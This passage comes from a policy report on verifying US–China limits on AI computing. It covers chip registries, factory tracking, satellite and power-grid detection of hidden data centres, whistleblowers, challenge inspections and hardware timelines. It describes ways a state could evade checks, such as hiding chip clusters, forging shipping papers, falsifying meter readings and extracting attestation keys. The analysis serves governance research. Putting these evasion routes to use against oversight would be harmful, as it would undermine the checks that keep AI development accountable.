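- *Energy and siting.* A million H100s need 700 megawatts for the chips alone, about the output of a medium-sized nuclear reactor. Few countries have that much power to spare and the confidence of both Washington and Beijing.

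The risks depend on whose models the site would train. If each state ran its own training jobs there, the main concern would be theft. If the states trained one model together, theft of the model would not be a concern because both would own it, but each would have to share the methods that gave it a lead.

### Lessons from nuclear fuel

States have shared nuclear fuel facilities for decades, for a similar reason: a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

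The IAEA has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to refuel a typical large reactor, for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. It is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. Donors gave about $150 million, and the IAEA had to negotiate transit with both Russia and China. The reserve shows that an international body can hold sensitive material in a third country. But uranium can be stored for decades with little attention, whereas chips have to run constantly to be worth anything and soon become outdated.

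Jointly owned enrichment plants are a closer match, and their history illustrates two of the risks above. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together through a company called Urenco, which still operates. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which was not a partner in the project and used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

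Iran part-owned a uranium enrichment plant in France but had no control over it. It had bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent $1 billion towards the company's plant. It cancelled its orders after the 1979 revolution. When it later asked for enriched uranium as a shareholder, France refused, and the two countries argued over the money until 1991.

Russia opened an enrichment centre at Angarsk to foreign partners in 2007. It reduced the risk of theft by letting partners buy a share and receive fuel while giving them no access to the technology. This arrangement suits a supplier and its customers, but two rivals that each wanted to inspect the equipment could hardly accept it.

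### Proposals for sharing AI computing

Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool AI resources for a common purpose can be verified today, because members of a joint institution can normally see how it uses what they contribute. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952 as an example of pooling in an area of vital national interest. It placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority. France and Germany had recently been at war, but by 1952 France and West Germany faced the Soviet Union together.

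The most ambitious AI proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else. Scher and colleagues doubt that a joint project would be safe now, because nobody knows how to control the systems it might build. They can imagine a globally monitored project once that problem is solved.

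Projects that are further along involve friendly countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The LUMI supercomputer in Finland, which has nearly 12,000 AMD GPUs, belongs to a joint European body. That body allocates half of the computing time, and the countries that helped pay for the machine divide the other half according to their contributions. This formula could be useful elsewhere, but the countries using it do not suspect each other of preparing for war. It may be possible to find a third country with enough energy, since the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. However, China would hardly regard a site under American export rules as neutral.

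### Work done somewhere else

If AI chips were allowed only at shared sites, an inspector who found 10,000 of them elsewhere would have found a violation, without having to work out what the chips had been computing. A better chip could not give inspectors this advantage. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology in 1946. It concluded that inspections alone could not keep national nuclear programmes peaceful, and that an international authority should own the dangerous facilities. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States presented to the United Nations, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs while the system was being set up.

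The inspector would still have to find any chips kept outside the shared sites. A state with a million chips could hand over 99 per cent and keep 10,000, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁵ in a month. Even perfect control of the shared sites would not reveal those 10,000. Scher and colleagues admit that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines it, and they rely on intelligence and short-notice inspections to provide the rest. The threat of losing the chips at a shared site would also deter such a state less, because it would still have the hidden ones.

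## What must inspections do that chips cannot?

Security features provide evidence only about the chips that carry them. If a state held 10,000 chips back from a shared site, their absence would not show up as missing heartbeats, because they would never have sent any, and every attestation from the state's declared data centres could still be genuine. The inspecting state has to look for hidden chips by examining factories, buildings and electricity use, and by talking to people.

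### Three tasks, and the one that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever a state has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under control. They divide the work into three tasks:

1. *Preventing escape.* Chips at monitored sites must not do forbidden work.
2. *Tracking new chips.* Every new chip must go from the factory to a monitored site.
3. *Finding hidden capacity.* Inspectors must locate existing chips that nobody declared.

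The drastic fallback for the first two tasks is to switch off monitored chips and stop making new ones. No such fallback exists for chips in unknown locations, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to fail first as thresholds drop. A lower threshold makes the first two tasks more expensive, but inspectors still know which sites and factories to watch. The search has to cover smaller facilities, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

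If states tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Any they missed would eventually wear out or become obsolete. This is optimistic for rival states, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Their confidence in tracking also depends on the supply chain having few firms, an advantage that China's own chip industry would reduce.

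### Counting the chips that already exist

An agreement needs a baseline count of chips, or a state could leave some off its register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

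Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on vendors' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and its totals for China exclude smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips.

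Researchers know the location of only some of the world's AI chips, though the share has risen quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 15 per cent in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of chips and the second a share of computing power. The remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites. Most of the sites in its database are in the United States, and it finds many through building permits, news reports and company announcements. China could learn a lot about American data centres from these sources, but a government with a secret site would try to keep it out of them.

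States have stronger tools for finding chips on their own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest using compulsory reporting, distributors' sales records and interviews with technicians who build data centres, while foreign inspectors oversee the process. They also consider a staged count, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. Inspectors could then start with the largest sites, but a state would have more time to hide smaller clusters.

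Small errors in the baseline count matter. If inspectors undercounted Huawei's roughly 2.3 million Ascends from 2025 and 2026 by 2 per cent, they would miss 46,000 chips, equivalent to perhaps 25,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under two weeks.

### Following new chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart judge that tracking chips from manufacture onwards works better than searching for undeclared data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors would monitor the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, then follow the chips through testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop wherever monitoring was not feasible. The two governments could also cap annual production so that neither built up a stockpile before leaving the agreement.

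Inspectors who count at several stages of production can expose a false figure at any one of them. For example, a packaging plant joins each processor to its memory. If the memory factories shipped enough stacks for 240,000 chips and the packaging plant reported only 220,000 chips, inspectors would want to see the missing stacks. Counting memory is especially useful in China because memory supply currently limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, which would give inspectors far more memory to account for.

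Factories also scrap faulty chips, so a state could claim that missing chips had been scrapped. If inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of the 1.5 million Ascend chips expected in 2026, they would not know what had happened to 15,000 chips. They would therefore have to watch the factory destroy its rejects.

A chain of custody records everyone who holds a chip between the factory and the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose following a random sample of chips through invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. They warn that companies can forge documents, and think these checks would be enough on their own only against actors of low to moderate sophistication. A government could get the carrier, the customs office and the buyer to produce matching false papers. Inspectors checking a rival state would therefore have to seal the containers themselves and be present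 when they arrived.

Inspectors could also watch what leaves a chip factory. Thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. A chip factory would be harder to watch, because one van can carry thousands of chips and inspectors would have to open boxes.

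### Checking the sites on the register

At a declared data centre, inspectors have to confirm that the registered chips exist, still work and have not been altered. They would have each chip in a random sample sign a message, and take some chips away for the laboratory examinations described earlier. In the smuggling case involving replica servers, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people who receive them, test whether equipment is running and look for signs that someone has replaced its labels.

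Ansari considers physical inspections usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor sites continuously. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that sign their footage, with each camera in view of another. They also suggest adding laser scanners, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a cheat would have to fool several systems at once.

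All of this protects only the sites inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991, partly because its routine inspections focused on individual facilities. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a state's nuclear abilities.

### Looking for buildings

Epoch AI recognises an AI data centre in satellite images by its external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of buildings at a site in Inner Mongolia from details such as blurred fans, which showed that the cooling was running. It estimates the site's capacity at 170 megawatts (MW), equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, from the cooling equipment and information about Huawei's chips.

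Smaller sites look more like other buildings. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of three site sizes and adds how long each would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, at the rate used in earlier examples.

| H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | 3 days |
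| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days |

The limit of roughly 10 MW comes from one open analysis, in which software found every data centre above that size but missed those below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis did not include sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI reports that some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious external cooling, but it expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

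### Looking for electricity use

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, if inspectors can trust the records. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips with their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Very few businesses have such a steady load. A utility in British Columbia compared readings from different points on its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Many of the growers were using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

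A cluster inside the premises of a large electricity user would not stand out in this way. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 H100s, and calculates how many random visits inspectors would need for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster in a secret network within two years. A network would need about 130 clusters to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, and inspectors would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year. A network performing 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety inspectors make.

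By the same calculation for the draft treaty's ceiling, one or two such clusters could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, and inspectors would need roughly 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year to find one. All these figures assume that inspectors never miss a cluster at a site they visit.

Parshall also assumes that the measurements are trustworthy and leaves out power generated off the grid. The method therefore suits a government policing its own companies. A rival government controls its own grid and could falsify the readings, unless both states guarded meters at many points on the network.

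The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since tightened its draft treaty to counter networks of small clusters. The original limit counted only processing speed, but clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory would now also have to register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says this would force a cheat to use five times as many sites for a frontier-scale run. It argues that nobody could keep tens of thousands of sites secret when technicians had to visit each one. By Parshall's figures, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 34,000 sites under the memory limit. But a run of 10²⁶ would take about 300 and one of 10²⁵ only 15, so the argument is much weaker for smaller runs.

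### People who know about a violation

A secret data centre needs electricians, network engineers and guards as well as AI researchers. If 300 people knew of one and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. If the government chose people so loyal or frightened that each had only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would fall to 26 per cent.

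The draft treaty is meant to raise these odds. It would ban retaliation, cancel any secrecy contract that prevented a report, and offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel. A 1949 American law set a precedent by allowing the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families. An informant would still have to get a message out, and the treaty could do little for anyone the government had already arrested.

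Interviews can reach people who would never volunteer information. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to follow many of their careers. If dozens of specialists left their jobs and would not say where they now worked, inspectors would have reason to look further. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The draft would let a researcher's home state supervise interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would describe a secret project in front of an official from their own government.

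National intelligence agencies can search without the rival's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests they first identify people and organisations likely to do forbidden work, then use informants, intercepted communications and financial records of hiring or chip rentals. It says AI projects will probably be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only things they need that take up much space.

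An intelligence agency may be reluctant to show its evidence, since that could expose an informant. The rival could also dismiss the evidence as invented. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

### Visits to suspected sites

In a challenge inspection, one state demands access to a place that the other may not have declared. Under the draft treaty, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles. Each state would receive at most 20 of these inspections a year.

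In Parshall's example of 130 clusters among 235,000 possible hosts, 40 random visits over two years would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding a cluster. Inspectors would therefore need a good reason to choose each site.

The draft also has a serious weakness, which is that either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, whose first members are those two states. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. On a council of two, that rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both states objected.

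Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time. These institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of verification, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-party treaties.

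This history suggests that Washington and Beijing would send their own inspectors and would want both kinds of promise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous remote monitoring, with visits when something looks wrong and routine visits to the most important sites. They would also let unusual readings trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have been unwilling to accuse violators with powerful allies. Automatic triggers would work only at sites that already had monitoring equipment, which a secret site would not.

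The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) gave the host nine hours to bring inspectors to a site they had named, and at first allowed 20 short-notice visits a year. Those visits were limited to sites listed in the treaty. Even nine hours' notice might be too long for AI chips, since a lorry could remove a container of 100 chips in minutes. Notice of 24 hours is reasonable only if observers reach the perimeter before the host learns which site they have chosen, or if the cluster is too large to move in a day.

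Inspectors' access also needs limits. Inspectors looking for a hidden cluster must see the rooms with heavy power and cooling, but they have no reason to read what is on the screens.

### When a state refuses

A state's refusal to admit inspectors is evidence that it is hiding a cluster, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a building contains a hidden cluster, and that a guilty state would refuse 90 per cent of visits. If an innocent state would refuse only 2 per cent, a refusal raises the probability of a cluster to 83 per cent. At a military base, where an innocent state might refuse 30 per cent, a refusal raises the probability only to 25 per cent.

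A state that obstructs inspectors may or may not be hiding banned weapons. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, and it later built nuclear weapons. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for much of the 1990s, yet American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing an inspection as a violation in itself and presume that it indicates a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The other side could then respond without proving what was in the building. But if the agreement also set a severe automatic penalty, a state could demand visits to its rival's most secret bases to provoke a refusal.

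Inspectors therefore need a way to answer a narrow question about a military site without general access to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a neutron detector, developed for the INF Treaty, that could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. At a suspected data centre, inspectors could measure the power entering the building. If it never exceeded 0.1 MW, the building could not be running many more than 100 H100s. If the building used several megawatts for other purposes, the host could cover sensitive equipment and show inspectors only the rooms that drew the most power. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows hosts to restrict access in this way.

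Both governments might still refuse inspections. In 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any suspected Soviet site, then retreated when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept, partly because American agencies did not want Soviet inspectors at their own sites. If a state closed a site to inspectors, an agreement could assume that all the site's power went to AI chips and count those chips against the state's allowance. A base with a 5 MW supply would then count as about 5,000 H100s, and the state could reduce that figure by letting inspectors measure more. Inspectors would also have to account for any generators on the base.

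In the table, "inspection" includes factory monitoring, remote sensing and intelligence as well as visits.

| Check | Evidence needed | What each contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as described | Both | Chips sign records of their work; inspectors rerun samples on a trusted cluster |
| Registered chips exist and are on site | Both | A signature identifies the chip; a visit shows where it is |
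| Nobody has altered the chips | Inspection | Seals, cameras and laboratory examination of a sample |
| Silent chips are broken or off | Both | Counters record activity; visitors examine dead chips and power meters |
| The register includes every existing chip | Inspection | Production and sales records, searches and interviews |
| New chips reach declared sites | Both | Factory counts and sealed shipments show how many should arrive; chips identify themselves on arrival |
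| No hidden data centres exist | Inspection | Satellites, electricity data, informants and intelligence, followed by challenge visits |
| Military sites contain no large undeclared cluster | Inspection | Power measurements and restricted visits |

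## What could be ready soon, and what would take years?

Most checks that rely on inspection could begin soon after an agreement, because they need people, cameras and existing records. Checks that rely on new hardware would take longer. Published estimates range from a few weeks to eight years, mainly because they cover different equipment and stages of the work.

### Weeks to months

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper says inspectors could visit data centres, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras "almost immediately with current technology". Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work also need relatively little preparation. States could exchange declarations in the same period, and inspectors could confirm that a site had shut down.

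These estimates assume that both governments have already agreed to admit inspectors, who would still need training, transport and lists of sites. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and began inspecting each other's declared sites about seven months later. In the first months of an AI agreement, inspectors could verify a complete shutdown at known sites, but they would have little independent evidence of what working chips were computing.

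### One to three years

Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install simpler separate devices in perhaps several months of focused work, since each device has a narrow purpose and older factories could make it.

Cankaya's requirement, not his forecast, is that states could install his system in weeks or months. He would use off-the-shelf parts and protect them with guards and cameras instead of waiting for new enclosures. He says engineers must first test the system to learn what causes its false alarms, and the two states must agree on how to investigate them.

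The shorter estimates look optimistic for the more complex devices. Cankaya and colleagues have only a schematic design for their network gateway and simulations of some of its parts, and Amodo's pilot covers a single rack. Power meters and seals are much simpler and could plausibly be ready first.

States could quickly buy the chips for a small trusted cluster, but agreeing on a building and procedures that protect both sides' secrets would take longer. Scher and Thiergart include mutually trusted data centres among the measures that need substantial work in advance, and Harack and colleagues still call for a roadmap towards building one.

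### New chips and enclosures

Estimates for new chips depend on how many old ones they must replace before the work counts as finished.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Making more secure chips and saturating the stock with them | 2–5 |
| Petrie and Aarne | From the start of work until the new chips displace older ones in frontier AI | 3.7–7.9 |
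| Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread widely | 5.5–8 |

The last estimate assumes that leading chip firms develop the chips. If they started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Rivals would also need time to agree on a design and examine each other's production.

A jointly designed enclosure that could resist a state laboratory also belongs in this group. Ansari quotes the designers of the FlexHEG, a sealed device with a guarantee processor, as saying that high physical security "could take several years". Their estimate does not include the negotiations that a joint design would require.

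### Twenty mechanisms, unevenly ready

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, coarse power monitoring, trade-data analysis |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
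| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | On-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Networking limits built into chips, training runs that several states must sign |

Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a multilateral treaty: on-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four still need research and development, so he concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature.

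The ratings are his own judgements from published work, and he chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Some of his evidence is out of date. He writes that confidential computing doesn't support jobs that run on several GPUs, but Nvidia's newer servers do support this. He also writes that no published study gives false-alarm rates for recognising training from power use, but Kimpson and colleagues have now estimated them. An agreement that relied on detection could do without off-switches, but it would still need some way to check how much computing the chips had done.

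For agreements between two states, Ansari favours location checks, remote attestation, export controls and supply-chain controls, and several of these are closer to being ready for use. They suit a state that wants to restrict what its rival can buy, but they would do less to verify a limit on chips that the rival makes and keeps at home. His list for multilateral treaties is therefore a better guide to verifying limits between rival states.

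### What states could verify with existing hardware

Harack and colleagues, writing in July 2025, are more hopeful even though they make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms improve rapidly. They also suppose that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties cover this work too. They still find that states could verify three kinds of agreement today:

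- *Sharing knowledge*, for example about AI risks. The receiving state can repeat the research, question the people who did it and compare the results with its own intelligence. It can rarely be sure that its partner held nothing back.
- *Sharing resources*, such as AI chips. A registry and controls on the supply chain can show that the right number arrived without tampering. The sender must accept some risk of misuse.
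- *Pooling resources* in a joint institution, for the reason given earlier.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing, such as a limit on compute, cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

Harack and colleagues therefore agree with Ansari about the present, but they see a faster way forward. In one of their schemes, existing confidential computing features would commit the operator to a record of each job, and a jointly secured data centre would test the records. In the other, network devices would create the records instead. The first scheme could start sooner because many chips already have the features, but researchers have since used cheap equipment to extract attestation keys from servers. Harack and colleagues would have both states inspect the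 hardware and monitor it continuously, which would make such an attack harder. They concede that the cost and timing of the second scheme are uncertain.

### The chips already sold

New security features do nothing for chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Replacing them all at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, though this estimate is crude because some models are cheaper and others more expensive.

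Chips without the new features will accumulate while designers work. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Huawei alone will make about 7.4 million AI chips in 2026. If they continued at that rate, the stock of chips without the features would reach 31 million after 18 months of development, or 50 million after four years, before the first chip with them went on sale. Replacing those chips would cost $0.9 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

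Waiting for old chips to wear out might take a long time. If 0.45 per cent needed replacement each year, as at the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, 98 per cent would still work after five years. If 2 per cent failed every month, the low end of IBM's reported failure rates, and nobody could repair them, about 30 per cent would still work after five years. Companies usually have a commercial reason to replace chips sooner, since newer ones do more work with the same electricity, but a state hiding a few thousand chips could accept the higher electricity use.

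*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governing only new chips is still worthwhile, because the ungoverned share of computing will shrink as the new chips spread. A smaller share helps with measures that need only broad coverage, but enforcing a fixed limit on training runs depends on the total amount of ungoverned computing. If 1 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips escaped control and ran at the H100 rate used in earlier examples, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, however many governed chips there were.

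Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chip makers' records and government registries, then recall some chips for retrofitting. They favour a low threshold for registration, because a registry is cheap and would make oversight easier to extend later.

A retrofit can record a chip's power use and network traffic, and an enclosure can show whether anyone has opened it. A retrofit cannot repair a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner may find it easier to separate a retrofitted device from the chip than one built in at the factory, and that the device needs extra protection on its way to the data centre. To retrofit 20.2 million chips in three years, technicians would have to handle about 18,000 a day, or 2,300 eight-chip servers. If the work met Cankaya's target of 1 to 10 per cent of the hardware's cost, it would cost $6 billion to $60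 billion.

### Does delay close the window?

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. It describes 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six as difficult, including the spread of untracked chips, and the other four as reversible, including the subversion of chip monitoring. If monitoring were subverted, states would have the fallbacks described earlier.

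Barnett argues that once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control far smaller clusters, because a model might need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Leading open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett wants governments to act early because, he admits, nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

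The strongest support for his case is that algorithms are improving. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP after five and a half years, the shortest time in the estimate Ansari cites for on-chip features. At the fastest rate, the compute needed would fall that far in 18 months. New chips designed to verify today's threshold could therefore arrive after the threshold had lost most of its value.

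Distributed training also weakens verification. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and one project that synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest models.

The concentration of computing in large sites helps inspectors. Barnett says the vast majority of AI computing capacity is in relatively few data centres, and larger sites are easier to find and worth monitoring permanently. But the number of chips outside large sites can rise even while the share outside them falls. Concentration therefore helps most with high thresholds, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, and much less with the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

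Better tools also help. Nvidia has extended its protected systems from single GPUs to whole racks, and researchers have begun to test power monitoring and re-execution against deliberate attempts at disguise. Some of that work has exposed weaknesses, so more research does not always increase confidence.

Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for governments to require new features until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. If development began in January 2027, even the fastest schedule he cites would end in mid-2032. This deadline matters most to a state that wants to impose features on other states. Two rivals that had agreed on a limit could each instruct their own manufacturers to add the features, though there would still be more factories to inspect as manufacturing spread.

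These trends make counting chips early more urgent than designing a perfect chip. States can improve a monitoring device later, but Barnett expects them to struggle to recover chips that have spread to unknown places. He also suggests selling small buyers remote access to computing instead of chips, so that fewer chips spread. His argument is strongest for the strict limits MIRI wants, and he acknowledges that the measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much lower assurance.

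### Who is paying for the research?

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which argued that the world lacks the means to deliberately slow AI progress across the industry. The statement asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that governments and companies would need to control the speed of automated AI research. It did not specify an amount of funding, a deadline or a type of hardware.

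The original page lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the request and put the number at more than 1,300 (*STATEMENT*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed building such tools with the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants AI companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

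Known grants aimed directly at this hardware are small. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, planned to distribute $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, mentions a treaty between the United States and China as one possible use. Ten million dollars would buy about 330 H100s and is 1 per cent of the budget Petrie assumed for a secret project to unlock governed chips.

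Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the company's testbed runs inside a government-funded European research institute, alongside the institute's ordinary computing jobs. The institute plans attacks on the equipment without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. This makes the results more credible than those from a developer's own tests, though the institute may lack the resources of a hostile state.

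Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a larger programme, Scaling Trust, which helps AI agents verify one another's actions. It belongs to an initiative with nearly £50 million, according to *ARIA Scaling Trust*. In a call that closed in March, ARIA (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million, some for research on trust between digital and physical systems. That research might help with sealed devices, but ARIA did not commission it to verify treaties.

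ARIA has also moved another programme, Safeguarded AI, away from international control. The original plan included a "gatekeeper" to check AI systems before use. ARIA now thinks countries are less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, and is focusing on making society more resilient instead.
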